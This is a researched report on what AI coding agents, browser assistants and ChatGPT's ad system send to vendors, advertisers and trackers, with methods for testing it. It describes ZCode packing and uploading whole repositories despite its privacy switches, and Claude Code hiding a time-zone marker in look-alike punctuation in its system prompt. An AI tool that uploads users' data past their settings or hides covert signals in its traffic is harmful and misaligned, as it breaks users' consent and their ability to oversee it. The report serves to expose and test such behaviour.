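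4. ZCode sends the archive straight to Alibaba Cloud, which notifies Z.ai that it has arrived.

Only Z.ai's servers held the private key. ferstar could not open the archive on his own disk, and neither could ZCode.

A search for canaries fails against this design because the proxy removes only the TLS layer and the archive inside stays encrypted. The size of the upload is still visible. ferstar learned what was in the snapshot from a plain-text inventory that ZCode had left on the disk. The public key arrives over a connection that the proxy can read, so a tester could in principle replace it with their own key and decrypt any archive the program then produced.

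The inventory covered 42,411 files, and 86.6% of the data came from the project's Git folder. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) breaks the Git data down into 196.1 MB of cached large files, 102.2 MB of objects that contain the full commit history, and a small log of local actions. Source code and documents made up about 13.4% of the total, according to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026). ZCode's filters excluded password and key files and anything over 1 MB, but 林 and 郑 report that an earlier rule admitted the Git folder, so the filters never applied to it. A key that a developer had committed and later deleted would have gone into the snapshot.

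The 313 MB archive never left the machine. 古月 attributes the failed uploads to its size. When ferstar tried with a small public repository of 538 files, the server accepted a snapshot of about 15 KB. Feng repeated the investigation on his own Mac and found a server confirmation for at least one snapshot. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reports that Feng saw at least three uploads. These observations establish that the upload mechanism worked, but they give little idea of how many projects Z.ai received or how large those were.

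ZCode had two privacy switches, and 林 and 郑 describe how ferstar traced both through the code. One, whose label translates as "Improve experience", controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data. The other, "Repository snapshot index", controlled only whether the server indexed a snapshot after receiving it. With both off, the program still packed and uploaded the project. The component that did this loaded at every start if the user had signed in, and ran before each prompt and after each completed task. ferstar counted up to 62 snapshots in one session. When he deleted the pending archive, ZCode made a new one within half an hour, and he eventually locked the folder so the program could not write to it.

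His conclusion about the switches came from reading code, whereas cereblab's conclusion about Grok Build came from a capture. Reading code can reveal conditions that a short test would never trigger, while a capture confirms what the program does with whatever flags the server has set that day.

| Setting | What it controlled | What it did not stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, training choice for individuals | Training, and with it retention | Sending of prompts and code | Anthropic's documentation |
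| Grok Build, "Improve the model" | Training | Upload of the repository | cereblab's capture |
| Grok Build, `/privacy` | Retention and deletion, by xAI's account | Sending | cereblab's capture |
| Grok Build, `disable_codebase_upload` in the user's configuration file | Sending of project snapshots | Session archives, which had separate switches | wetlink's test |
| ZCode, "Improve experience" | Training | Packing and upload of the project | Code analysis, as told by 林 and 郑 |
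| ZCode, "Repository snapshot index" | Indexing on the server | Packing and upload of the project | Code analysis, as told by 林 and 郑 |
| Z.ai's no-retention option | Retention of model inputs and outputs | Sending; storage by the batch and file interfaces | Z.ai's terms, as told by 澎湃新闻 |

Only one of these seven settings kept project files on the machine, and it was a line in a configuration file that few users would have known about.

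### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised for codebase data uploads in its official user group on the evening of 18 September. *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company traced the problem to a "codebase index" that helped users return to earlier points in a session and roll back changes. The index also supported Repo Wiki, which writes documentation for a project. Generating a wiki page could trigger an upload of the repository, and Z.ai said it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready. The feature had been on by default after its launch. The company said it had fixed the problem, and gave every user an extra reset of their weekly allowance.

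This explains some of what ferstar found. He argues that a key only the server can use serves only to let the server read the code at any time. He is right that rolling back changes on the user's own machine would not need such a key, but writing a wiki on Z.ai's servers would, because the servers have to read the code to describe it.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the explanation. ZCode took a snapshot before every prompt, whether or not the user wanted a wiki page. Z.ai's documentation now describes Repo Wiki as working without the Git history, so it is unclear why the history made up so much of the upload. 林 and 郑 also report a changelog entry of 16 September about reducing the memory used by "repository snapshot upload". Engineers do not usually optimise something they regard as a fault, and somebody deleted the entry after the story broke. The privacy policy covered material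 that users submitted "through conversation", which does not seem to describe a background snapshot.

Z.ai denies having used the code for training. 林 and 郑 explain that it would have been valuable for that purpose, because a project's history records how programmers changed the code and why. A snapshot before each prompt, combined with a record of whether the user undid the result, would also show which of the model's edits people accepted. But they think a rushed product decision and reused packing code fit the evidence better, since a company gathering training data would be unlikely to collect hundreds of megabytes of cached large files. Their explanation seems more likely, although it rests only on what the archive contained.

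Z.ai then removed Repo Wiki and the upload path in version 3.14.0, and on 21 September it published ZCode's source code. It also brought in two outside assessors. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used. The security company NSFOCUS reported that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and everything in it.

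These checks suggest that the files are gone from that location, but they cannot show whether anyone read or copied them beforehand. ferstar confirmed that the upload code had disappeared from the published source, but Stan reports finding only two commits there. The missing history might have shown when the uploads began and what earlier versions collected. According to 古月, Z.ai also kept a closed version alongside the open one. As with Grok Build, published code is weak evidence of what the ready-made installer does unless outsiders can build an identical installer from it.

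虎嗅's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) reported on 26 September that nearly 400 developers had joined groups to press claims against Zhipu, and that users were still asking for records of what older versions of ZCode had uploaded. 虎嗅's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026) describes one of the most detailed complaints, a letter from Chengming Technology, a company in Taiyuan, alleging that ZCode had uploaded its source code and database passwords. Smith (2026), in *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo*, relays a Reuters report that Chengming later retracted the allegation, citing "wrong evidence" without further explanation.

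### A marker inside Claude Code's model traffic

ferstar noticed ZCode's snapshot because it took up hundreds of megabytes of disk space. Much smaller records can travel inside requests that an agent has to send anyway, and a developer known as Thereallo found one in Claude Code 2.1.196 at the end of June 2026.

Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) describes how Claude Code altered its system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with the user's request. One line of the prompt gave the date, as in "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Claude Code changed characters in this line according to the address it was sending requests to and whether the computer's time zone was one of two, Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi. The line still read as ordinary English on screen, and only Anthropic's server or someone who examined the underlying character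 codes could detect the difference.

Punctuation can carry information because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes several characters that look almost the same. If a program can choose among four characters that look like an apostrophe, each choice conveys two bits, enough to sort users into four groups. A second position with two possible characters doubles the number of groups to eight. In general, independent positions with n₁, n₂, … possible characters can distinguish n₁ × n₂ × … groups, and the request hardly grows.

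An Anthropic engineer confirmed the code on X and called it "an experiment we launched in March". It was meant to catch unauthorised resellers of Claude accounts and to protect against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Malwarebytes suggests that a US government order of 12 June restricting foreign access may have prompted the marker, but the experiment began in March, so it must have had an earlier cause.

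The design fits the stated purpose. A reseller's server sits between the customer and Anthropic, so Anthropic sees the reseller's network address instead of the customer's. A marker in the prompt survives this forwarding unless the reseller removes it, which would have been easy if the marker had been openly documented.

Critics objected to the concealment more than to the data. A time zone is a minor fact, and a vendor that serves a customer directly can already guess the country from the network address. But Claude Code can read files and run commands on a developer's machine, and Malwarebytes argues that people who accept this risk expect bugs and some telemetry, but not a hidden channel. 林 and 郑 consider the marker far smaller in scale than the uploads from Grok Build and ZCode, but think it raises the same question of whether users knew. The objection is strong, because the secrecy that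 made the marker useful against resellers also meant that honest users could not refuse it. Anthropic removed the code soon after the discovery but did not publish a detailed account. Alibaba banned Claude Code from its workplace over the matter.

None of the usual precautions would have caught this marker. Switching off usage reporting does not affect the system prompt, and blocking the reporting addresses would not have helped because the marker went to the model's address with the user's request. The marker barely changes the byte count, and a canary search looks only for the tester's own strings.

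Comparing two captured system prompts from the same version, with one condition changed between them, would reveal a hidden marker that depends on that condition. For example, the tester sets the computer's time zone to Berlin for one run and Shanghai for the next, keeps the user prompt and the date the same, and compares the requests byte by byte, because two different apostrophes may look identical in a text editor. The tester can also vary the interface language, the account and the address of the model server. Malwarebytes also recommends capturing full requests in a test environment and searching them for unusual Unicode characters, which works even when the tester has not guessed which condition triggers the marker.

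The test setup may affect the result. 林 and 郑 list proxy settings among the signals that Claude Code read, and a tester who routes the agent through mitmproxy has usually changed those settings. A transparent proxy avoids this problem because it needs no setting in the program.

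## Finding out what AI browsers and assistants send to vendors and advertisers

A tester can fill a coding agent's folder with invented files and see which ones leave the machine. A browser assistant instead works on whatever page the user has open, which may be a bank statement or a letter from a doctor. Some assistants are extensions for an ordinary browser such as Chrome, and others are built into an AI browser such as Perplexity's Comet. An intercepting proxy works for both kinds of browser assistant, but the tester needs website accounts as well as test files.

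### How an assistant reads a page

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, describe how an extension gets at a page. Its background program runs for as long as the extension is active and can insert scripts into every page the user opens. A script inside the page reads the contents and passes them to the background program, which sends them to the vendor. Assistants differ in what they take:

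- The page's code. The browser holds each page as a structured document, the DOM, with all its text and links. It often includes text that the page is not showing at the moment, such as the contents of a closed menu.
- The visible text. TinaMind, one of the extensions that Vekaria and colleagues tested, appeared to read only the part of the page inside the window.
- A screenshot, which shows images and typed text along with everything else on the screen.
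- The contents of form fields, including what the user has typed but not yet submitted.
- The page's address alone. Perplexity's extension sent the address when the user asked for a summary, and the company's server then fetched the page itself.

Suppose a taxpayer has typed a social security number into a refund form and asks the assistant what "filing status" means. An assistant that sends the page's code would normally send the form's labels without the number, because browsers keep typed values apart from the code. A screenshot would include the number if it was on the screen. An assistant that reads form fields would send the number even if the user had scrolled past it. If the assistant sent only the page's address, the vendor's server would fetch an empty form.

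Assistants also differ in when they send data. Two of the ten extensions in the audit, Sider and Copilot, responded automatically whenever the user ran a web search. Five waited until the user called them, and three did some of each. Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that any of the ten recorded scrolling, clicks or page visits when the user wasn't using the extension.

### The design of the 2025 audit

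The researchers chose the ten most widely installed Chrome extensions that could show answers alongside Google search results, chat about a page and summarise it. These had almost 11 million installations in total. For each experiment, they opened Chrome with an empty profile, installed one extension and recorded the decrypted traffic with mitmproxy. If the vendor accepted temporary email addresses, they created a new account each time. Otherwise they reused one Google account and cleared its history, but they could not confirm that the vendors' servers had deleted the data from earlier runs.

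They then visited 20 websites with each of the ten extensions, for a total of 200 experiments. Ten of the sites were public, including CNN, Wikipedia and Amazon. The other ten held personal information behind a login, and included a university health portal, Gmail, a bank and the site of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. On each site they made the same clicks every time, asked the extension for a summary, and asked a follow-up question about something on the page.

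The researchers used their own accounts on the private sites. This made the test realistic, since the health portal showed a real visit record, but anyone who repeats it sends their own records to ten vendors. A second email account filled with invented messages would be enough to test many of the same behaviours.

### What the ten extensions sent

Nine of the ten extensions sent the question and the page's contents to the vendor's own server, which then called a model, often one from another company such as OpenAI or Google. Users of these extensions may therefore disclose a page to two companies. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent questions directly to the user's own ChatGPT account.

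Harpa sent the full code of the page on all 20 sites, including health records, student records and private messages. It also put the user's name and location in the instructions to the model. Its Chrome store page claimed "we do not collect or sell userdata", and the researchers call the contradiction a clear violation of Harpa's stated practices. The data disclosures they tabulated for Harpa also contradicted that claim, since they listed website content and web history.

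Merlin was the only extension that read what users typed into forms. It collected the social security number entered on the IRS page for tracking a refund. Several extensions could answer questions about a patient's details and medical history after summarising a page of a health portal.

Vekaria and colleagues argue that this violates HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and FERPA, the US student records law, but that is doubtful. HIPAA applies to health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and FERPA applies to schools, so neither clearly covers an extension that a patient or student chose to install. If the laws don't apply, users have less protection than the researchers assume.

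The extensions missed or garbled the titles on Netflix, the preferences on Tinder, and the transaction amounts and card digits on the site of Chase, a US bank. The researchers attribute this to the extensions' failure to read "shadow" elements, which are parts of a page that the browser keeps in a separate structure. A vendor could remove this accidental protection by improving its page reader.

Two extensions limited collection by design. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website. Perplexity's server fetched pages without the user's cookies, so it could not open those behind a login. The server still received the page's address and the user's question, although the disclosures tabulated for the extension listed no data collection.

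Some extensions also sent data to outside companies. Merlin's background program contained the script for Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use a product, and sent Google the user's question as typed. Sider and Merlin sent user identifiers to Google Analytics. TinaMind sent chat and user identifiers to an analytics server on Google's main domain, where the browser can attach the cookies of a signed-in Google user, so Google could link the chats to a Google account. Harpa and MaxAI sent the page's address to Mixpanel, an analytics company, along with events such as "chat_ask".

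Vekaria and colleagues point out that the developers could use such data to build audiences for advertising across Google's products. The researchers recorded the transfers but didn't observe any resulting advertisements.

| Extension | Installations | Outside companies that received data | Profile still in use in a new tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 4 million | Google Analytics: user identifiers | Yes |
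| Monica | 2 million | Microsoft's translation service, rarely | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Google | 2 million | OpenAI, to answer the question | Yes |
| Merlin | 1 million | Google Analytics: questions and user identifiers | Partly |
| MaxAI | 800,000 | Mixpanel: page addresses | Partly |
| Perplexity | 500,000 | None named | No |
| Harpa | 400,000 | Mixpanel: page addresses | No |
| Wiseone | 90,000 | None named | No |
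| TinaMind | 50,000 | Google: chat and user identifiers | No |
| Copilot | 30,000 | None named | Yes |

The table leaves out the companies whose models the vendors' servers called, because that traffic does not pass through the user's browser. The last column comes from separate experiments on profiling.

### Testing whether an assistant builds a profile

To find out what the vendors did with the data, Vekaria and colleagues invented a user, a rich man in southern California who was born in the 1980s and likes equestrian sports. They told the assistant his location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and asked about each one after revealing it. For wealth, for example, they wrote that they owned a $100 million mansion, a private jet and a casino, then asked "Am I rich?" and allowed only yes or no as an answer. At the end they asked all five questions together and requested three holiday activities.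 If the list included something with horses, they counted the answer as personalised.

They ran this under four conditions. In the control, they asked the questions without revealing anything. In the search condition, they typed the revealing sentences into Google, or into the assistant's chat if the assistant did not respond to the search. In the browsing condition, they visited ten web pages, two for each attribute, without using the assistant. In the summary condition, they visited the same pages and had the assistant summarise each one. They repeated every experiment three times and reported the majority answer. They asked the final questions twice, once in the same tab and once in a new one.

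Answers in the new tab are better evidence of a stored profile, because an assistant in the original tab can reread the conversation. After the search condition, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider used the profile in both tabs. Harpa identified all five attributes in the original tab and none in the new one. Perplexity and TinaMind showed almost no profiling under any condition.

In the control, Sider and Monica answered yes to the questions about age and horses before they had been given any information. They gave the same two answers after browsing, so these don't show that either assistant had picked up anything from the pages. MaxAI and Merlin provide better evidence, because they gave no positive answers in the control and one or two after browsing. Copilot picked up nothing from browsing, but after summarising the pages it had the user's location and interests, even in a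 new tab. Asking an assistant to summarise a page thus seems to reveal more to it than visiting the page with the assistant installed.

An assistant may have stored data even if it answers that it knows nothing about the user. TinaMind did not profile the invented user, but it sent identifiers to Google's servers. A tester should therefore examine the network traffic as well as the assistant's answers about what it knows.

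The audit tested particular versions of ten extensions in early 2025, and vendors may since have fixed the worst behaviour or added more. It did not cover full AI browsers, which can see at least as much as an extension. Someone who uses one of these extensions can repeat the easiest part of the test by opening a disposable page with a canary in its text, typing another into a form, asking for a summary, and searching the captured traffic for both.

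### The addresses that Comet sends to Perplexity

Comet sends data even when nobody has asked its assistant anything, according to a test that one user ran on version 141 and repeated on version 149 on 27 June 2026. The user turned off every switch in the privacy and security settings, including those for improving search suggestions, disabled the assistant, and cleared the browsing data. The user then typed the address of a personal website and pressed Enter. A proxy recorded a request to a Perplexity server whose path contained `autosuggest`. The request body included the page's address in a field called `source_tab_url`.

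The path's name suggests that the request belongs to the feature that proposes searches as the user types. Perplexity may need the address for that, but the tester had switched off the settings that appear to control suggestions. As with Grok Build's "Improve the model", the obvious setting did not control whether the data was sent.

The tester concluded that Comet sends Perplexity every address the user visits, but the published recording does not prove this because it shows only one visit to one home page. The same result appeared eight versions later, which makes a temporary fault unlikely. The recording also does not show whether Perplexity receives the full address of a page or only the site's name. This matters because full addresses often contain search terms or the title of an article.

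A tester could find out which visits Comet reports, and how much of each address it sends, by opening several pages whose addresses each contain a different canary. The tester would type one address, follow a link to another and open a third in a private window, then search the capture for the canaries.

TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that Comet blocks ads and trackers by default, and that a panel on its home page lets users stop the assistant from acting on particular sites. Neither control would affect requests the browser itself makes to Perplexity.

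### What OpenAI and Perplexity say they collect

Perplexity's privacy notice confirms that Comet collects browsing data. The version of 5 July 2026 explicitly lists browsing history, local data and usage patterns, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' terms. An automated reading of the notice by Terms.Law (2026) found that Perplexity records the history of people who use Comet with a synced account, depending on their settings, and grants requests for deletion only if the law requires it. The capture shows that at least some addresses reach the company's servers, though a user who has turned syncing off might expect no record of their history.

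OpenAI no longer offers its AI browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as its last day, about a month after the announcement. Atlas stored "browser memories", which were facts and insights from the user's browsing but not the full text of the pages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns that deleting ChatGPT conversations does not delete these memories, and that users should not assume that uninstalling Atlas does. Former users can ask for deletion through OpenAI's Privacy Portal.

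Atlas also had two settings that controlled what OpenAI could train on. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, "Include web browsing" covered the pages the user visited. The general setting for chats covered page content that the user attached to a question in the sidebar, and browser memories that informed a chat. A user who switched off only the browsing setting would still have allowed training on the pages they asked about.

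OpenAI has since moved these functions into ChatGPT. The desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies and history. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has allowed the site or chosen a more permissive setting.

For tasks that need the user's own logins, OpenAI offers an extension for Chrome. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the permissions that Chrome requests at installation, which may include reading and changing all data on all websites and reading the browsing history from all devices where the user is signed in to Chrome. OpenAI's software applies narrower rules. It asks the user for permission before using each new site and every time before it reads the history. The user can turn off only the site prompts.

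OpenAI says it keeps no separate complete record of what happens in Chrome. It stores browsing activity only when that activity becomes part of the conversation, for example as page text, a screenshot, a tool call or a summary. In a long task, this may include nearly everything the agent looked at. The user's ordinary ChatGPT and Codex data controls apply to this stored activity, so people who allow training on their chats should expect that permission to cover these pages too.

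Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* describes Side Chat, a related feature from July 2026 that answers questions about the page the user is viewing. If the user has enabled browser history, ChatGPT can also refer to pages they visited recently.

A newer feature, Computer History, records interaction events as someone uses a Mac, including outside the browser, and turns them into notes that ChatGPT can use later. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the feature takes no screenshots, records no audio and leaves out private browsing. The Mac stores the event files for up to 48 hours, and the notes stay there as plain text until the user deletes them. Other programs running under the same account may be able to read them.

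OpenAI still receives data that is "stored locally". Its servers process the events to write the notes, although the company says it does not keep the event files afterwards unless the law requires it. MacStories explains that when a question draws on the notes, ChatGPT also sends them to OpenAI as part of the prompt. A capture would show both transfers, and a canary typed into an ordinary document could show whether the events contain the text or only record that somebody was typing.

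Google and Microsoft have each released features that do more of their processing on the user's device. In 2025, Vekaria and colleagues described a version of Chrome that Google was testing, in which websites could use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs inside the browser. They also described Microsoft's Recall, which recorded the user's screen and processed the recordings on the computer.

### Perplexity's plan for advertising

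Perplexity was already experimenting with sponsored follow-up questions in April 2025, when its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explained why the company wanted a browser. *Perplexity's Comet browser raises privacy questions over data collection* (2025) reports that he wanted data from "outside the app", such as purchases, travel and general browsing, to show "hyper-personalized" ads. It's FOSS quotes him as saying, "We plan to use all the context to build a better user profile". He added that the company might show ads in Discover, its news feed.

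Comet appeared that July, and the 2026 privacy notice documents the first half of the plan, the collection of browsing history. It is less clear whether Perplexity carried out the second half. ConductAtlas reports that a revision of 23 July 2026 says Perplexity does not sell personal data or send prompts and conversations to advertisers, and that the revision also describes the company's own measurement of advertising. Terms.Law, which read the notice two weeks before that revision, found that Perplexity shared data with advertising partners for targeted advertising.

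The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a company can keep prompts from advertisers and still share an identifier or a record that someone visited its site. Neither shows that Perplexity uses Comet's browsing history to choose ads.

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) describes a proposed class action, filed in San Francisco on 31 March, which alleges that trackers on Perplexity's home page give Meta and Google full access to users' conversations. A tester can easily check part of this allegation by typing a canary into Perplexity's search box and using a proxy to look for it in requests to those two companies.

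### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI has gone much further than Perplexity in selling advertising. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

According to OpenAI's user page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company selects ads by default using the current conversation and basic context such as general location and language. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also lists the user's device. If the user has enabled personalised ads, OpenAI can also use past chats, saved memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. The initial release in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not include personalised ads, though OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*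 already provides for them.

Advertisers supply the ad, a landing page and "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product may be relevant. The hints are not exact-match keywords. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the ad auction.

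OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a relevance-weighted second-price auction but does not give the formula. In the usual version of such an auction, an ad with bid b and estimated relevance r gets the score b × r, and the highest score wins. The winner pays only enough to keep first place, which is b₂r₂ / r₁ if the winner is ad 1 and the runner-up is ad 2.

Suppose a user asks which mattress suits two people of very different weights. A mattress shop bids $3 a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.8, for a score of 2.4. A furniture chain bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3, for a score of 1.5. The shop wins and pays 1.5 / 0.8, or about $1.88 a click. If the system knew nothing about the conversation and rated both ads at 0.5, the chain would win with 2.5 against 1.5. What the user types therefore affects which ad appears and how much OpenAI earns from it,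 so the company has a commercial reason to interpret conversations closely.

Pages that ChatGPT reads for a user may also affect the ads that user sees. OpenAI says that ads reflect the current chat thread, and page text the assistant reads during a task becomes part of that thread. OpenAI does not say whether its ad system uses this text, so it is safer for users who get ads to assume that it can.

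### Who sees ads, and where they do not appear

OpenAI shows ads to people on the Free and Go plans, but not to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu subscribers, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It identifies those accounts using the person's stated age and a model that considers how old the account is, when it is usually used and the general topics the person discusses. The exemption for minors therefore depends on analysing how people use the service.

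Temporary Chats have no ads. A Free user can also turn off ads, but then gets fewer messages and loses some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI does not place ads next to conversations about sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics, so the physiotherapist search described earlier should produce no ads, at least while the conversation is about back pain. On the same page, OpenAI does not say whether a conversation about health can influence which ads appear in a later chat about something else if the user has personalisation and memory switched on.

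### What an advertiser learns

OpenAI says that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases, and the amount they have spent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (November 2026) reported that advertisers could also buy through two outside companies, while OpenAI continued to decide where the ads appear.

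A user who clicks on an ad discloses more. The click opens the advertiser's website, which receives the visitor's IP address as any site does. According to the guide for advertisers, they can also add fixed tracking parameters to the landing page's address. A shop could run one ad with hints about nurseries and another with hints about student rooms, and give each its own parameter. It could then infer that a visitor who arrived through the first ad had probably been discussing a baby, though it could not be certain, because the hints only guide how ads are matched to conversations.

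Users can also write to an advertiser directly. OpenAI tells them that an advertiser sees only the messages they send to that advertiser. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as business-sponsored agents that people can start a conversation with after clicking an ad. Anyone who uses one should treat the conversation as one with the business.

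### How OpenAI learns about purchases

Advertisers want to know whether their ads lead to sales, so OpenAI has to connect a click in ChatGPT with a purchase on another company's website. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains the procedure, which for the mattress would go as follows:

1. The user clicks the ad. OpenAI adds a reference called `oppref` to the end of the landing page's address.
2. The shop's page contains the OpenAI Pixel, a piece of code that reads the reference and stores it in a cookie belonging to the shop's own site.
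3. The user buys the mattress, perhaps some days later. The Pixel, the shop's server or both report the purchase to OpenAI, with the reference.
4. OpenAI checks that the purchase falls within the permitted time after the click and adds it to the advertiser's total.

Browsers that block third-party cookies don't prevent this, because the cookie belongs to the shop.

If the reference is missing, for example because the user bought the mattress on another device, the Pixel can identify the customer from contact details. It finds these in forms that it recognises on the shop's website, hashes them with SHA-256, and sends the result to OpenAI. Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters, so the shop does not send the address itself. But the same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match.

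Hashing in this way protects the address from someone who has no list to compare it with, but a company that has the customer's address on file can still link the purchase to the customer, and the feature is designed to find that match. A hashed phone number is even less protected, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number.

OpenAI also advises advertisers to send all purchases they are permitted to share, including those without a click reference. A shop that follows this advice also reports purchases by customers who never clicked an ad in ChatGPT. Presumably some of these customers pay for a plan without ads, since the shop cannot know which plan a customer is on. OpenAI requires advertisers to inform visitors and to obtain consent where the law demands it, and says that its reports show campaign performance, not individual activity.

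Srinivas wanted a browser so that Perplexity could learn about purchases made outside its app. OpenAI gets some of the same information from the shops. It is also expanding its sources, and in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) it announced more measurement tools and partnerships with companies that attribute sales to ads.

OpenAI also says in a help article that it shares "a bit of information" with selected partners to market its own products. For example, a Free user may see an ad for the Pro plan on another site. This sharing is separate from the ads inside ChatGPT, and the controls for those ads would not necessarily affect it.

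### Checking the advertising data

Users can see part of this process without a proxy. The menu on each ad in ChatGPT includes "About this ad", which explains why the ad appeared, and the Ads controls list the user's ad history and the topics OpenAI uses. Users can delete this data, and OpenAI then removes it from its servers within 30 days. Users who turn off personalisation still see ads based on the current conversation.

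On the advertiser's side, a tester can click an ad, look for `oppref` in the URL of the page that opens, and then record the traffic while filling in the shop's order form with a canary email address. The raw email address should not appear in requests to OpenAI, but its SHA-256 hash, which the tester can calculate beforehand, may well appear. The Pixel puts contact details into a standard form before hashing them, so if the tester types the email address with capital letters or stray spaces, the calculation has to standardize it in the same way.

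The signals used to choose an ad are harder to test, because OpenAI combines them on its own servers. A tester can adapt the method of Vekaria and colleagues by creating two Free accounts with personalisation enabled, mentioning a passion for polo in one of them, and later asking both the same neutral question about holidays in a new chat. If ads for riding trips appear more often in the account that mentioned polo, past chats have probably influenced the choice. Bids and budgets change from hour to hour, so the tester should question both accounts at the same time and repeat the test on many days. Running the comparison again with "Past chats and memory" switched off would show whether that setting stops past chats from influencing ads.

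## Testing what websites and trackers learn when an agent browses

The websites an agent visits keep their own records of each visit, and so do the companies whose code those sites embed. A tester can capture some of this data with an intercepting proxy. The records also depend on what the agent does on the page, such as which button it presses on a cookie banner, so researchers build test pages and watch how agents behave on them.

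### What happens on a page that carries advertising

Suppose the agent looking for a physiotherapist opens a health magazine's article about back pain, and the magazine earns its money from ads. Loading the article sets off a sequence roughly like this:

1. The browser requests the article. The magazine's server receives the network address, a description of the browser, and the magazine's own cookies from any earlier visit.
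2. The browser loads scripts from the other companies the magazine works with. Each of them can read the identifier it stored earlier or set a new one.
3. A banner asks for consent to tracking. On many sites, much of the advertising code does not load until somebody accepts.
4. For each ad space, a script contacts one or more ad exchanges, which are companies that auction the space while the page loads.
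5. The exchange sends a bid request to companies that might buy the space. It usually contains the article's address, the type of device, an approximate location and, where one is available, an identifier for the visitor.
6. The bidders reply within a fraction of a second, and the browser loads the winning ad, sometimes with further trackers.

Losing bidders in an ad auction also receive the bid request, so a visit to an article about back pain can disclose the visitor's likely health problem to companies that never show that visitor an ad. A proxy on the user's machine records what the browser sends to the exchange, but the exchange passes the details on from its own servers, so the tester cannot see everyone who receives them.

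Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, measured how many tracking companies an agent encounters by sending two agents to 2,000 popular websites. One used Browser Use, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a browser. The other was their own program, SuperScraper, which works from screenshots. They then opened the same addresses with an ordinary automated browser. The Browser Use agent encountered trackers from an average of 6.0 organisations per page, against 4.0 for the ordinary browser. For SuperScraper, the averages were 7.2 and 4.3.

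Twenty-six people also browsed some of the sites. The agents encountered about 1.7 times as many tracking organisations per page as these participants did, but they stayed on each page four or five times as long. When the researchers counted only the part of each agent's visit that matched the length of the participant's, the Browser Use agent no longer encountered more organisations than the participants, while SuperScraper still encountered 1.28 times as many.

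An ordinary automated browser that stayed longer on its pages encountered no more trackers, though, so time alone does not bring them in. Consent seems to matter more. Pages with consent-management software were 28% of the pages in the comparison with the ordinary browser but accounted for more than 60% of the agents' extra trackers. In a separate run with the Browser Use agent, scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains loaded within ten seconds of a confirmed click on a consent banner, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. The new domains included ad exchanges such as PubMatic and identity services such as ID5, which help advertisers recognise the same visitor on different sites.

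### Whose visit the record describes

The magazine and its trackers record a browser's visit. Whether they can link the visit to the user depends mainly on where the browser runs and which profile it uses.

| Where the agent browses | Network address | Cookies | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's remote browser | A data centre's | None from the user's own browsing, though the vendor may keep those from earlier tasks | The vendor's machine |
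| A local browser with a fresh profile | The user's | None at the start | The user's computer |
| The user's everyday browser | The user's | All existing cookies and logins | The user's computer |

A browser fingerprint is a combination of properties, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, that a script can read and use to recognise a browser without a cookie. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected the fingerprints of seven agents on a website they built for the purpose. Local agents such as Claude for Chrome mostly showed the properties of the computer they ran on. Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta, had the same fingerprint in nearly 97% of its runs, with a clock set to UTC and no installed fonts.

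When Manus browses, a tracker learns a good deal about Meta's servers but little about the customer until the agent logs in or types a name. If the agent runs on the user's computer with a fresh browser profile, the tracker finds no cookie, but the network address and fingerprint may still suggest that the visitor is the person who uses that computer every day. If the agent uses the person's everyday browser, the tracker can recognize them by the cookies already stored there.

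A remote browser can also build a history of its own. To check for this, Ukani and colleagues made a page that stored the time of the visit in a cookie and two other kinds of browser storage. The page also tested whether a link had the colour of one already visited, and whether an image loaded within five milliseconds, which suggests a saved copy. They sent each agent to the page, then sent it back in a new session, once immediately and once an hour later. They added the later visit because Google's Project Mariner took time to save its state.

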